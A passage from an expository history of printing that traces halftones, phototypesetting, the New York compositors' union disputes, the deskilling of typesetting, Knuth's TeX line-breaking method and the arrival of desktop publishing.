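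Photographic reproduction removed the wood engraver from the process. Pen-and-ink drawings had no greys, so the printer could reproduce them without a halftone screen. He photographed the lines onto a zinc plate and etched away the rest. This "line block" cost between eight and fifteen cents per square inch in 1893, or a few dollars for a magazine page. Many artists took up pen and ink because they could trust the reproduction. The humour magazine Life filled its pages with such drawings, including Charles Dana Gibson's fashionable "Gibson girls". Joseph Pennell, a prominent illustrator, wrote in 1895 that the new processes had freed artists to think and draw for themselves.

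Halftones also let photographs compete with drawings. By 1901 photographs had replaced drawings in much of the illustrated weeklies' news coverage, although editors still used sketches to explain an event or express a point of view. Illustrators clearly gained control over how their work looked in print. It is less certain whether they gained jobs overall, because no one seems to have counted them as Barnett counted compositors.

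### Fidelity and interpretation

Linton's 1879 attack on Cole's exact copies was bad-tempered, but his argument was reasonable. He argued that because a wood engraving consists of lines and a painting does not, an engraver who imitates brush marks concentrates on the surface of the paint and may lose the shape of the thing painted. An engraver who understands drawing can choose lines that bring out the form. In 1882 Linton also warned that if the goal was only manual skill in copying, new processes would replace that skill.

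His colleagues were not persuaded. In February 1880 Harper's New Monthly asked seven leading engravers to reply, and all but one, an old friend, criticised him, according to the Melton Prior Institut's *Linton*, a catalogue of works by and about him. One engraver wrote that he had constantly consulted Linton's engravings but would not take such liberties with an artist's design. The objection was serious, because readers who buy a magazine to see a Leonardo have some claim to see his decisions rather than the engraver's.

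Linton's forecast was right, because engravers who aimed at exact copying were competing with the camera at what it did best. But his own kind of engraving did no better commercially, since publishers would not pay ten times as much for interpretation. Collectors and museums sought out the New School prints he despised.

Other critics objected to the number of pictures. Sidney Fairfield complained in Lippincott's Monthly Magazine in 1895 that the public had gone "picture mad", and a contributor to the Atlantic in 1904 thought that pictures were crowding out the reader's imagination, as Clio History's *The Attack on Gift Books* recounts. Some said the text now existed to illustrate the pictures. We can check that complaint by measuring the space each took up, but harm to readers' minds is harder to check, because nobody at the time tested what people understood or remembered. Mott's account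 gives some reason to doubt the harm, since the middle-class adults who bought the new picture magazines were also joining study circles in large numbers. The biggest, the Chautauqua Literary and Scientific Circle, had 100,000 members in 1892.

Readers went on buying magazines full of halftones, although Richard Watson Gilder, the editor of the Century, had predicted in 1899 that they would tire of photographic reproduction and return to original art.

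William Ivins, the curator of prints at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, made the strongest case for the halftone. In *Photography and the "Modern" Point of View*, an essay from about 1928, he argued that handmade pictures revealed more about their makers than about the objects they showed. A scholar in New York could not use engravings to compare drawings in London and Vienna, because each engraver had changed the drawings in his own way. Photographs made the comparison possible, and halftones allowed whole collections of photographs to be printed in books that cost no more than a single photograph. To show the difference, Ivins printed a detail of a Vermeer painting twice, once as a halftone and once from a wood engraving by Henry Wolf. He conceded that the engraving might be "better in itself", but he thought readers could learn far more about Vermeer from the halftone.

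Ivins also believed that the camera improved art, since artists no longer had to spend their skill on accurate copies. That is hard to test, because painting was changing for many other reasons. His claim about fidelity is easier to test, because a museum can hang both prints beside the Vermeer. He went too far in calling the halftone entirely impersonal, because it could darken or lighten a picture, and for years engravers altered the plates by hand.

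Estelle Jussim answered Ivins in *Visual Communication and the Graphic Arts* (1974). According to the Melton Prior Institut's summary, she defended Cole and the New School as experimenters who combined photography with engraving, and treated the older style as a set of standard line patterns for predictable subjects. Her account makes the break less sudden than Ivins's. Wolf had cut his Vermeer over a photograph printed on the block, so both pictures Ivins compared were based on photographs. The Institut objects that she was unfair to Linton, who never worked in the standardised style she named after him.

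News artists also reconstructed events they had not seen, a skill that fidelity to a painting and beauty of line don't measure. When an assassin shot President Garfield in 1881, Leslie's artists reached the railway station two hours later, interviewed witnesses and drew the scene. Their picture combined about a minute of events, showing Garfield's surprise, the bystanders' alarm and the gunman's arrest together. A camera could not have taken such a picture, but readers could not tell which details the witnesses had misremembered. When President McKinley was shot in 1901, Leslie's printed dozens of photographs but no picture of the attack. The closest was a photograph of the place where it happened, with an X marking the spot.

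## Phototypesetting and the end of the typesetting trade

By 1901 photography had replaced most engraving of pictures, but printers kept casting type from metal for another half-century. American newspapers began to try phototypesetting machines in the 1950s, and most gave up their Linotypes during the 1970s. The Linotype had brought compositors shorter hours and, eventually, more jobs, but their trade disappeared with the change to phototypesetting. Film alone might not have ended the trade, but punched tape and computers automated the decisions that had made Linotype operators hard to replace.

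### Setting type with light

A phototypesetting machine holds a negative of the alphabet, with clear letters on a dark background. In *How I became a phototypesetter*, Berry describes a simple model he learned to use in Seattle in 1977. Its negatives were on a strip of film wrapped round a fast-spinning wheel. When he typed a letter, light passed through the film just as that letter went by and left a black image on photographic paper. The machine then moved along by the width of the letter. Spaces needed no metal, since the machine just moved further before the next exposure.

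This model could set one typeface in one size. The shop soon added another that held four typefaces and used a series of lenses to enlarge the same negative to different sizes. Hot-metal machines, which cast type from molten metal, needed a separate set of matrices, or molds, for each size. Using one negative for all sizes was cheaper, but letters drawn for one size can look too thin or too heavy at another.

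The exposed paper came out of the developer as a galley, a long strip of text one column wide. Workers dried it, waxed the back, cut it up with a knife and pressed the pieces onto a board marked out as a page. The wax held the paper down but let them peel it off and move it. Headlines came from a separate machine, and workers pasted them on too. The printer then photographed the whole board to make a plate. To correct a misspelt word, somebody set the line again and stuck the new strip over the old one.

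Making up a page in metal had taken long practice. Type is a mirror image of the printed letter, and compositors learned to read it upside down. They also had to fill every gap with metal so that the page would hold together on the press. Anybody could read a pasted page, and its gaps could be left empty. Paste-up still required an eye for alignment and some sense of layout, but a beginner could do useful work much sooner.

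### Tape, and a computer to end the lines

Teletypesetting separated the keyboard from the casting machine. An operator typed on a device that punched holes in a paper tape, and a Linotype or similar machine read the tape and cast the lines of type. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022), which compares how American unions responded to automation, explains that tape punched in a newspaper's own building raised output only modestly. Tape punched elsewhere was the greater threat. By 1951 wire services such as the Associated Press were selling stories on tape, so one operator could set the same story for many newspapers.

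The operator punching the tape still had to decide where each line ended. The Linotype's wedges had automated word spacing, but the operator had to notice when a line was nearly full, judge whether another word would fit, and divide the word correctly if it would not. In a narrow column, this happened every few seconds and slowed the typing.

In the early 1960s printers began to give this job to computers. The computer stored the width of every character and added up the widths as it read the text. When the next word would not fit, it hyphenated the word if it could, then spread any leftover space equally between the words, as the wedges did. The typist no longer had to decide where lines ended and could type the whole article as one continuous stream, producing what printers called "idiot tape".

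Dividing words at the ends of lines was the difficult part. The noun *present* is divided as *pres-ent* and the verb as *pre-sent*, so a program that works only from spelling cannot reliably choose the right division. Printers could give the program a list of exceptions and have a proofreader catch the remaining mistakes, or they could have it divide fewer words and accept wider gaps between words.

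Typesetting by computer required few new inventions. *The Future Role of Computer Based Systems in the Graphic Arts Industry* notes that tape readers, punches and computers had existed for years, and people only had to work out how to apply them. Printers adopted computers quickly, with about 200 in use or on order worldwide within three years of the first, unsuccessful attempt to use one at a newspaper, according to the National Academies' *Computerized Publishing*. Savings came more slowly. In 1969 Daniel Melcher, chairman of the publisher R. R. Bowker, wrote that very few publishers reported any net saving from their computers, as Improbable Research's *Computer Usefulness, 1969 and Now* (2012) recounts. Both smaller publishers and those twice their size expected the savings to arrive once they had doubled in size.

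Cheap machines still left some decisions to the operator. Berry's four-typeface model exposed each line as soon as it was full, so he had to plan ahead. Near the end of a line he kept pressing a key to mark where a word could be divided, and the machine printed a hyphen only if the line ended there. A person was again deciding where to divide words, but now it was a typist who had never served an apprenticeship.

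Large newspapers went further and gave their reporters terminals connected to the typesetting computer. The computer set type directly from what the reporter typed, so nobody had to key the story again. In a 1981 interview (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*), New York Daily News printer Helen Zalph complained that reporters could now correct a story without the printers seeing it. In the old composing room, printers chased out any outsider who touched a piece of metal.

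The table shows where each part of the compositor's work had gone at a large newspaper by about 1980.

| Task | With the Linotype | With terminals and phototypesetting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the copy and correcting its punctuation | Operator | Reporter or editor |
| Typing the text | Operator | Reporter |
| Ending lines and dividing words | Operator | Computer |
| Spacing the line | Wedges | Computer |
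| Applying the typeface and size | Compositor | Computer, following stored instructions |
| Assembling the page | Compositor, in metal | Paste-up worker, with knife and wax |

By 1980 a large newspaper could do all four tasks on Southward's list, from reading the copy to justifying the lines, without a compositor.

### The New York contracts

New York's newspaper compositors delayed these changes for about 25 years. They and their foremen belonged to Local 6 ("Big Six") of the International Typographical Union. The union first demanded that only its members operate the new equipment, then set rules that made it expensive to use.

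The publishers also prepared to manage without printers in case of a strike. In the late 1940s the New York Times hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at about $20,000 a week, to practise producing the paper on Vari-Type machines, a kind of office typewriter. Time's *Manhattan Project* reported that the trial edition looked almost normal except for its larger type. In 1948 the union accepted a contract that allowed substitute processes only during a strike, and in 1955 the publishers agreed that tape and photographic typesetting were union members' work.

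Under one 1961 agreement, a newspaper that wanted to use tape had to train twice as many operators as it needed. Trainees received full union pay during the 70-week course, which cost another $2,000 per student. A paper that needed ten operators would pay $40,000 for the courses and about 27 years of one person's wages before the system was fully staffed. By 1962 only newspapers that printed editions in other cities had found tape worthwhile, because they could use the same tape several times.

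In December 1962 the union struck over pay and automation, and the city lost its main daily newspapers for 114 days. According to Freeman's *Working-Class New York*, the settlement strictly limited the use of tape and banned layoffs caused by it. The next contract went further, with the publishers promising to install no automated equipment without the union's approval and to pay all direct savings from outside tape into a fund for the printers. This left publishers little reason to use the tape except speed. An essay on graphic design in Post45 dates this contract to 1964, but Parker's account relies on a New York Times report of April 1965.

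The mediator Theodore Kheel called the veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers, according to Time. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, but the union wanted half the wage savings, and the owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine. The Long Island Star-Journal said in 1967 that it would go out of business unless it could automate. The union refused and went on strike in March 1968. The paper closed for good and its printers lost their jobs, though it may have failed even if the union had agreed.

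By 1974 the union's position was much weaker. In 1973 its president, Bertram Powers, had disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show and see the latest photographic equipment. In May 1974 the other unions crossed the picket line during a dispute at the Daily News, and according to History of Information, the paper printed two million copies a day without its printers.

Even so, Powers obtained an eleven-year contract that guaranteed every regular printer and substitute a job for life, even if the two sides never signed another contract. In return, the Times and the Daily News could automate without limit and shrink the workforce as people left. The guarantee covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each printer also got six months' paid leave. Freeman puts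 the bonus for retiring at $2,500, while Parker writes of early retirement bonuses of up to $15,000.

The publishers may have agreed because a guarantee limited to existing workers gets cheaper every year as they retire or die. A strike at the Times would also have been costly, since the paper still depended on its 160 Linotypes, which it used until July 1978.

The union's votes suggest that members feared losing their jobs more than they disliked the machines. In 1961 they rejected a contract that allowed some use of tape, then passed it by only 3,798 to 3,548 after a new bargaining committee failed to win better terms. In 1974 they voted 1,009 to 41 for a contract that gave the publishers unlimited rights to automate but, unlike the 1961 contract, permanently protected everyone's job.

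Parker argues that the type of union explains the resistance. A union that represents a single occupation bears nearly all the losses when a machine replaces that occupation, while a union covering a whole factory also has members who gain. The typographers' history fits this quite well. When their union accepted the Linotype in 1888, it still included press workers, engravers and others, who formed their own unions between 1892 and 1904. But the technology had changed too. The Linotype needed a trained operator, whom the union could reasonably hope to supply, while a story that arrived on tape from the Associated Press needed almost nobody to set it.

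Compositors at News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, had no such guarantee. On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 of the company's workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping in east London. Journalists there typed their stories directly into computers, and members of the electricians' union helped run the plant. The printing unions picketed for just over a year before they gave up. Those dismissed included press workers and clerical staff, so not all 5,500 jobs were lost to phototypesetting. Rival newspapers soon made similar changes, usually by negotiation.

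### Jobs and pay

The New York guarantee protected individual printers but not their trade. According to Zalph, by 1981 the Daily News had half as many printers as when the new system began, and together they were doing almost twice as much work, or nearly four times as much per printer. She thought they could do more if there were demand for it.

At the Times, the number of union printers fell from 1,200 in 1960 to barely 300 after the national union's merger in 1986, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union*. If the 810 people covered in 1974 are counted on the same basis, about a third of the jobs disappeared while the union still had its tight controls. More than 60% of the remaining jobs disappeared afterwards, although the Times had promised to keep everyone who wanted to stay.

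According to Bolshevik Tendency, a Trotskyist group that blames the union's leaders for accepting such contracts, the union's national membership fell from 103,000 active members in 1960 to fewer than 50,000 when it joined the Communications Workers of America. Membership is only a rough guide to the number of compositors, because it leaves out typists who set type in shops the union had never organised. The total number of typesetting jobs probably fell by less, but many of the new jobs were of a different kind.

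*Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets* (Dertouzos and Quinn, 1985), a RAND study of American daily newspapers, found that displaced workers with long-term agreements were likely to receive some compensation for losing their jobs. The Seattle Times offered its Linotype operators a lump sum to leave. One of them, Jim Behrend, who had served an apprenticeship in Switzerland, used the money to open the print shop that later hired Berry. The shop did not require Berry to have any training, as long as he could type well.

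*Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) is the longest study of the American trade, using data on the printing industry from 1931 to 1978. Wallace and Kalleberg concluded that printers' skill had fallen, largely because firms had moved to methods that used more machinery. They argued that shrinking profits after the Second World War had pushed large firms to make this change. Their data end in the year the Times stopped using hot metal, so they cover tape and early computers better than reporters' terminals.

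Pay data from many countries show a similar decline. *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) uses wage reports that governments sent to the International Labour Organization to compare machine compositors with press operators, who worked in the same industry but whose jobs survived. In the paper's fitted trend across 156 countries, compositors earned about 19% more than press operators in 1953 and about 3% less in 2008.

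The comparison with press operators removes the effect of changes across the whole printing industry, such as a general fall in demand. But presses changed too, so part of the shift may reflect press operators gaining skill. Kunst fitted a straight line, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether pay fell suddenly when a country adopted phototypesetting. The official definition of a machine compositor covered both Linotype operators and people typing at computers. The figures therefore measure pay for a job title, and some people who held it in 1953 may have done better or worse after leaving it.

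Unions probably slowed the fall in the United States. *Accounting for Labor's Share* (Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich, 1984), which covers printing and publishing from 1946 to 1978, found that workers received a larger share of the industry's income when their unions were stronger.

### Did the skill disappear or move?

The best-known explanation of such changes comes from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American writer who had worked as a coppersmith and in publishing. He argued that managers use technology to separate the planning of work from its execution. Once a machine or manual contains what the craftsman knew, the employer can hire cheaper workers and control them more closely. Sociologists call this deskilling, meaning that a job changes so that people with less training can do it.

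In *Farewell, Etaoin Shrdlu*, a documentary about the last night of hot-metal typesetting at the New York Times, a compositor said that his 26 years of knowledge were "all locked up in a little box now called a computer", as Post45 recounts. The title comes from the first two columns of keys on a Linotype.

Braverman's claim about motive is harder to test. Publishers wanted to cut the wage bill, so they would have wanted tape even with the most obedient workforce. But the Times also spent $20,000 a week on typists, mainly to make a strike less damaging. Cost and control both mattered in New York, and the records of the dispute do not show how much each contributed.

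His critics reply that new technology often creates jobs that need more skill than the old ones. Lewis (1997), in *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, looked for both effects in another printing trade as it converted to computers. In 1995 he interviewed 48 people, most of them at six American firms, about the work of strippers, who assembled pages from pieces of film. One retrained stripper told him that he enjoyed solving new problems every day. Another had headaches and trouble sleeping for six months and felt helpless when the computer gave the wrong result. A supervisor thought it was easier to teach computing to a printer than printing to somebody who knew computers, which suggests some of the old knowledge was still valuable, at least while firms were converting. But one of the firms had dismissed many of its strippers.

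For typesetting, the critics are right that somebody still needed the skill. Programmers had to turn the rules for dividing words into instructions, and designers took over choices about type that compositors had often made. Design work grew considerably after desktop publishing arrived. But a fifty-year-old Linotype operator could not easily become a programmer, and the reporters who took over the typing did not really become typesetters. Kunst found the same pattern across manufacturing. Craft workers' share of jobs fell by about four percentage points a decade, while the shares of less skilled production work and white-collar work each rose by about two. He found little sign that other production workers had gained skills comparable to those the craft workers lost.

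The British sociologist Cynthia Cockburn interviewed London newspaper compositors during the change to computers for *Brothers* (1983) and questioned how much of their original skill was real. She argued that skill is partly what a worker can do and partly what a job requires, but also a label that organised men had won for their own work and denied to women's. The new machines had the same keyboard as an office typewriter. Many compositors were slower on it than the typists they looked down on, and some felt they had been given women's work.

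Barnett's evidence from 1904 counts against any strong version of this argument. Non-union employers could have hired typists to run the Linotype but chose trained printers, so the printers must have offered more than a label. Seventy years later, Behrend's shop was willing to hire a typist because its machine and the simpler page assembly required much less of a compositor's knowledge.

Cockburn's argument is stronger on pay. A shop that advertised for a good typist and offered no training still needed skill, because fast, accurate typing takes a long time to learn. Women had usually learned it at school or in earlier jobs, at no expense to the typesetting shop. Compositors had trained at work, under rules that limited how many people could learn the trade. Part of their higher pay had therefore come from the scarcity those rules created, and that part disappeared when employers could recruit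 from the much larger number of people who could already type.

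## Typographic quality in mathematics, from metal type to TeX

The figures on compositors' jobs and pay do not show whether the pages got worse. Mathematics is a good test, because formulas are harder to set than plain text and their faults are easier to see. A formula can mix roman, italic and Greek letters in three sizes, with some symbols stacked above others. Printers called mathematics "penalty copy". Even with a Monotype, which cast the letters automatically, a compositor had to build complicated formulas by hand.

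### Twelve styles in one journal

The best dated record comes from Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University. In *Mathematical Typography* (1979), the printed version of a January 1978 lecture, he described going through the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, which had filled more than 230 volumes since 1900. He grouped volumes that appeared to be printed in the same style and ended up with twelve groups. The table combines three similar groups from the 1960s.

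| First year | Volumes | Typesetting | Knuth's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 to 13 (part) | Metal | Old-fashioned, with a good italic *x* |
| 1912 | 13 (rest) to 24, except 23 | Metal | Greek alpha almost identical to italic *a* |
| 1922 | 23 | Metal | The most pleasing of all |
| 1923 | 25 to 27 | Metal, set in Germany | Fine formulas, cramped text |
| 1926 | 28 to 104 | Metal, set in Wisconsin | Quite satisfactory, but with mismatched subscripts |
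| 1962 | 105 to 168 | Metal, set in Israel, then mostly Britain | Formulas look more crowded |
| 1972 | Most of 169 to 198 | Varityper typewriter | An "unfortunate circumstance" |
| 1973 | Six volumes from 179 to 198 | Computer | Far better than the typewriter, but not wholly satisfactory |
| 1974 | Most of 199 to 224 | IBM Compositor typewriter | Too painful to look at |
| 1977 | 225 onwards | Computer | Improving, with some faults |

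The typographic quality of the Transactions rose and fell over seventy years while the journal was still set in metal type. When its finest volume appeared, the journal was running 18 months late, according to a report in the society's Bulletin at the time. Knuth suggested that this delay might be why the society changed printers. The society had the next volumes set in Germany to save money, and their text was cramped.

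By the early 1970s the society was publishing much more. The Transactions filled 104 volumes in its first 62 years and more than 125 in the next 16. Skilled compositors' pay was also rising, and the society turned to special typewriters, whose output the printer could photograph directly. Beeton, a member of the society's staff, describes how they worked in *Developments in Technical Typesetting*. The IBM machine had a separate ball of characters for each typeface, so a typist had to change balls to put a Greek letter into an italic formula. To correct a mistake, the typist typed a patch, laid it over the error on a light box, cut through both sheets with a razor blade and taped the new piece into the hole, with white paint to hide the edges from the camera.

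These typewritten volumes were the worst in Knuth's record, and he stopped submitting papers to the society when the IBM volumes began in 1974. The journal's quality fell because the society replaced expensive skilled work with the cheapest method that could still produce a formula. The alternative might have been to publish fewer papers or charge more for them. Phototypesetting was not the cause. In the same period, the society produced six volumes with a computer system that came from a research project on controlling phototypesetting machines, and Knuth thought those looked far better.

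All of this evidence comes from one man, who was a demanding judge. He also had a reason to dwell on bad printing, since he used the same lecture to introduce his own typesetting system. Some of his complaints were matters of taste, such as his preference for one shape of italic *x*, but anyone with the volumes can check others. An alpha that looks like an *a* is a fault in fitness as well as execution, because the two letters can stand for different quantities. His refusal to submit papers is stronger evidence than his descriptions of the printing, since it meant giving up a place to publish.

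### The proofs of Knuth's book

The poor typography in Knuth's own book came from the new process, phototypesetting. His publisher, Addison-Wesley, had produced the first edition of the second volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* with Monotype machines, but had changed to phototypesetting to save money by the time he revised it. He received the new proofs in 1976, according to Beeton, Berry and Walden in *TEX*, a history of the system he went on to write.

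In *Remarks to Celebrate the Publication of Computers & Typesetting*, Knuth (1986) recalled poor spacing, especially in the formulas, and letters that looked terrible beside the originals. In an interview recorded in 2006, Web of Stories' *Poor quality typesetting on the second edition of my book*, he said that the machine had placed letters inaccurately on the film, that some were darker than others, and that the subscripts were in a different style from the rest of the formula.

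The uneven darkness and misplaced letters were new with film, but the mismatched subscripts were older. By Knuth's account, the Transactions had printed them in metal type from 1926 to 1961. Manufacturers took months to draw a letter and turn the drawing into metal moulds, so they had little time for the less common symbols, and printers of mathematics used whatever small letters they could get.

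Phototypesetting also handled changes of size worse than hot metal did. Hot-metal type had separate moulds for each size, and a good designer changed the proportions as well as the scale. For example, if a 10-point letter has thin strokes 0.3 points wide, a lens that reduces it to 5 points for a subscript shrinks those strokes to 0.15 points, and they may print faintly or break. A designer drawing a 5-point letter would make the thin strokes relatively heavier and the whole letter a little wider. Typographers call these separate designs optical sizes. Headlines and paragraphs can often do without them, but a formula puts two or three sizes side by side, which makes any mismatch visible.

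Spacing was difficult for a different reason. Most typesetting programs treated text as a row of characters, but the parts of a fraction or a square root are arranged in two dimensions. Beeton recalls general programs that set ordinary prose well but could not handle formulas with several levels. Another system let operators place each symbol on a screen by hand, and reportedly the same expression could look quite different in two chapters of one book because different people had typed the chapters.

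The manufacturers had little reason to solve these problems. The new machines worked well enough for newspapers and magazines, which bought far more typesetting, and Knuth said in the Web of Stories interview that in mathematics "nobody cared". Addison-Wesley offered to reset the book by Monotype, but Knuth declined because the people who could set mathematics that way were retiring or dying, and he expected the same trouble with later volumes.

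In February 1977 Knuth saw proofs of another book from a digital typesetter, which divided the page into squares, about 1,000 to the inch, and made each one black or white. He could not see the squares even under a magnifying glass, because ink spreads slightly and smooths their jagged edges. Good printing now depended on choosing which squares to make black, a problem he knew how to work on. That May he began to design a typesetting program, TeX.

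### How TeX breaks a paragraph into lines

An author using TeX types formulas as ordinary text, with commands such as "\sqrt" for a square root. TeX turns every letter, fraction and line of text into a rectangular box, and joins the boxes with adjustable spaces that Knuth called glue. Each piece of glue has a normal width, a preferred limit on stretching and a strict limit on shrinking.

Computer typesetting programs of the time worked as a Linotype operator did, filling each line as well as they could before starting the next and never going back. Knuth pointed out that moving a short word down to the next line often gives a better paragraph, but a program can't determine this without examining the later lines. He and his student Michael Plass devised a method that chooses all the line breaks in a paragraph together.

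TeX first works out how far the spaces in a possible line must stretch or shrink. Let *r* be the change the line needs, divided by the total change its spaces allow. A line that needs 4 units of extra width, with spaces that can stretch by 5 units altogether, has *r* = 0.8. The manual for TeX, which Helbig (2020), in *Suggestion for The TeXbook*, quotes, defines the line's badness as approximately

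badness = 100 × *r*³

Because *r* is cubed, doubling the stretch makes a line eight times as bad. TeX then converts badness into demerits, the quantity it tries to keep low. For an ordinary break between words, the standard settings, which *low level TEX lines* explains, give

demerits = (10 + badness)²

TeX adds 10 to each line's badness score and squares the total to get the line's demerits. Squaring makes one terrible line count for more than several mediocre ones, and the 10 gives every line a small penalty, so TeX tends slightly toward paragraphs with fewer lines. It adds further demerits for hyphenating a word, and 10,000 more if a tight line comes next to a very loose one. *Line-breaking algorithm* (Thomas, 2005) illustrates these additions with a calculation.

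A notice from the rowing club shows the effect: "On Sunday the rowers will hold a short race from the old lock through the town." For simplicity, suppose that every letter and full stop has the same width and the column is 32 letters wide. A normal space is one letter wide and can stretch by one letter or shrink by half a letter.

| Method | Line | *r* | Badness | Demerits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
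| Line by line | On Sunday the rowers will hold a | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | short race from the old lock | 4/5 = 0.80 | 51 | 3,721 |
| | through the town. | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole paragraph | On Sunday the rowers will hold | 2/5 = 0.40 | 6 | 256 |
| | a short race from the old lock | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4 | 196 |
| | through the town. | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The line-by-line method keeps "a" on the first line, where it fits perfectly. The second line is then four letters short, and "through" is too long to squeeze in, so the five spaces stretch to 1.8 letters each. The total is 3,921 demerits. Moving "a" down widens the spaces in the first line to 1.4 letters but narrows those in the second to about 1.3, and the total falls to 552. The last line adds the same demerits either way, because TeX fills the end of a paragraph with blank space that can stretch without limit.

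A long paragraph has too many possible layouts to try them all. With 100 places where a line could end, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about a million million million million million. TeX avoids this by remembering only the best way to reach each break. If *f*(*j*) is the lowest total for the text up to break *j*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the demerits of a line running from break *i* to break *j*, then

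*f*(*j*) = the smallest value of *f*(*i*) + *d*(*i*, *j*), over all earlier breaks *i*

In the notice, the lowest total is 100 for a break after "a" and 256 for a break after "hold". For a break after "lock", TeX compares 100 + 3,721 with 256 + 196, keeps the second route, which totals 452, and discards the first. This method needs at most about *n*² steps for *n* possible breaks, though in practice the time usually grows in proportion to *n*. The full program also keeps separate records for tight and loose lines so that it can penalise adjacent lines whose spacing clashes.

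TeX first tries to set a paragraph without hyphenating anything. If every layout contains an unacceptably bad line, it hyphenates as many words as it can and tries again, according to Knuth's notes on the program, reproduced in *Breaking paragraphs into lines*. A careful hand compositor could also go back and move a word, but this was slow. Knuth thought computers could do the job better than all but the most dedicated compositors.

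TeX avoids only the faults that somebody has assigned a numerical penalty. Typographers dislike consecutive lines that begin or end with the same word, because a reader's eye can jump from one to the other, but TeX has no rule against this. For *Similarity Problems in Paragraph Justification*, Verna (2024) used a program with TeX's method to set 1,524 paragraphs of *Moby Dick* in a column about 10 centimetres wide. When a layout without such repetitions was possible, the method still chose one with them 26% of the time. Adding a strong penalty for repetition removed the problem from half of the affected paragraphs. Verna did not claim that all of these looked better, since avoiding a repeated word can loosen the spacing.

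### Letters took longer than layout

Knuth also needed typefaces, and wrote a second program, METAFONT, to draw them. Most companies made digital letters by photographing existing type and tidying up the result. In METAFONT, the designer writes a short program for each letter. In the early version, this program described the path of an imaginary pen. For a 3, the pen started thin at the left, swept up and over the top, widened as it came down the right-hand side, and narrowed again towards the middle.

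About twenty numbers controlled features such as the thickness of the thin strokes and the height of the lowercase letters. A designer could change them to produce a bold typeface or one without serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters. This also made it practical to restore optical sizes. A designer could make the thin strokes of a subscript relatively heavier without redrawing the alphabet, and every symbol would change to match.

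Knuth expected the whole project to take six months to a year. He finished a first set of 128 characters in about two months, although the letter *S* alone took him three days and nights without sleep. But he later recalled that text layout took about two years to reach the standard he wanted, and that it took him seven years to make letters he began to like.

Work on layout went faster than work on type design, partly because printers already had rules for layout that a programmer could state and check. Type designers relied more on seeing that a curve was wrong. Knuth had to learn this from them, and in 1981 Matthew Carter, Charles Bigelow and Kris Holmes were criticising hundreds of his sample sheets. He eventually stopped using the single pen stroke as the basic model. The 1984 version of METAFONT let a designer specify the inner and outer edges of an *O* separately, which was closer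 to how type designers worked. Professionals told Beeton and colleagues that becoming a competent type designer typically takes seven years, and computers had not shortened the training.

### Who used TeX, and who paid for it

The new edition of Knuth's book came out in 1981, five years after the bad proofs. The mathematical society was enthusiastic about his lecture and sent a group to Stanford for a month to learn TeX, but the program was less finished than the society had thought. It first used TeX for a membership list and a sales catalogue. Its research journals did not publish papers submitted in TeX until 1984, twelve years after the first typewritten volume of the Transactions.

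By 1986 TeX had thousands of users and had been used to help produce several dozen books. Many people started using it through LaTeX, a version from about 1983 in which authors mark a heading as a heading and leave its appearance to the program. TeX became popular among mathematicians and physicists, and some publishers put authors' files straight into production. Verna still calls it a de facto standard for digital typography and lists Adobe's page-layout program InDesign among the systems based on or inspired by it. METAFONT spread much less, and publishers who use TeX now mostly combine it with typefaces made in other formats.

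No later survey of the Transactions is as thorough as Knuth's, so judgments of how far its quality recovered rest partly on reputation. Knuth said experiments had proved that Time magazine would look much better in TeX, but he was judging his own program. The wide use of TeX by people who could have chosen something else is better evidence, although many of them also valued that it was free and ran on almost any computer.

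This recovery came from an academic project, not from ordinary competition among typesetting firms. Knuth was a professor who had a sabbatical year to work on it and help from about a dozen graduate students over the course of the project. Public research grants paid for some of the work, and a private foundation gave $1 million to finish it. Knuth then gave the programs away, so a publisher could have well-spaced formulas without paying for the years of work behind them, much as a printer in 1929 could use a revived typeface without paying a designer to draw it.

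Compositors did not return when quality recovered. Authors took over much of the typing, and Beeton notes that graduate students and younger staff had a particular reason to learn TeX, because many university departments were cutting secretarial support. Authors gained control over their formulas, since no one else could introduce errors while retyping them, but they also took on work that a publisher had once paid for. Publishers had to combine articles from many authors into one journal, even though some authors ignored the standard commands for headings and other structure.

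## Desktop publishing and the new amateur typesetters

TeX let authors set mathematics without a compositor, but they had to describe the page in typed commands. Desktop publishing programs, which appeared in the mid-1980s, let users arrange the page on the screen with a mouse. These programs spread far beyond universities. Designers, editors and office workers, many with no training in typesetting, took over work that typesetting shops had charged for.

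### How the page got from screen to paper

In *The Desktop-Publishing Phenomenon*, Seybold (1987) traced the idea of desktop publishing to the Alto, an experimental computer that Xerox built in 1973. It had a mouse and a screen that the computer controlled dot by dot, so it could show different typefaces and pictures. Xerox's commercial successor, the Star, came out in 1981, but its printing equipment cost $30,000. Apple's Lisa had a similar screen and cost $10,000, but it did not come with a printer good enough for publishing.

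Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984. Its screen showed a page roughly as it would print, which was known as WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get"). A year later Apple added the LaserWriter, a $7,000 printer that printed 300 dots per inch. Aldus's page-layout program, PageMaker, also came out in 1985, according to the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing*. It let users combine text and pictures on a page and see the result before printing. Seybold credits Paul Brainerd, the president of Aldus, with coining the term "desktop publishing".

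The remaining part was PostScript, a page-description language from another new company, Adobe Systems. A PostScript file lists the typeface, size and position of each piece of text and stores letters as outlines instead of dots. A processor in the printer works out which dots to print. The same file could therefore go to a LaserWriter for a proof and to a professional typesetting machine for the final version. Allied Linotype, the successor to Mergenthaler's company, adapted its typesetting machines to accept PostScript.

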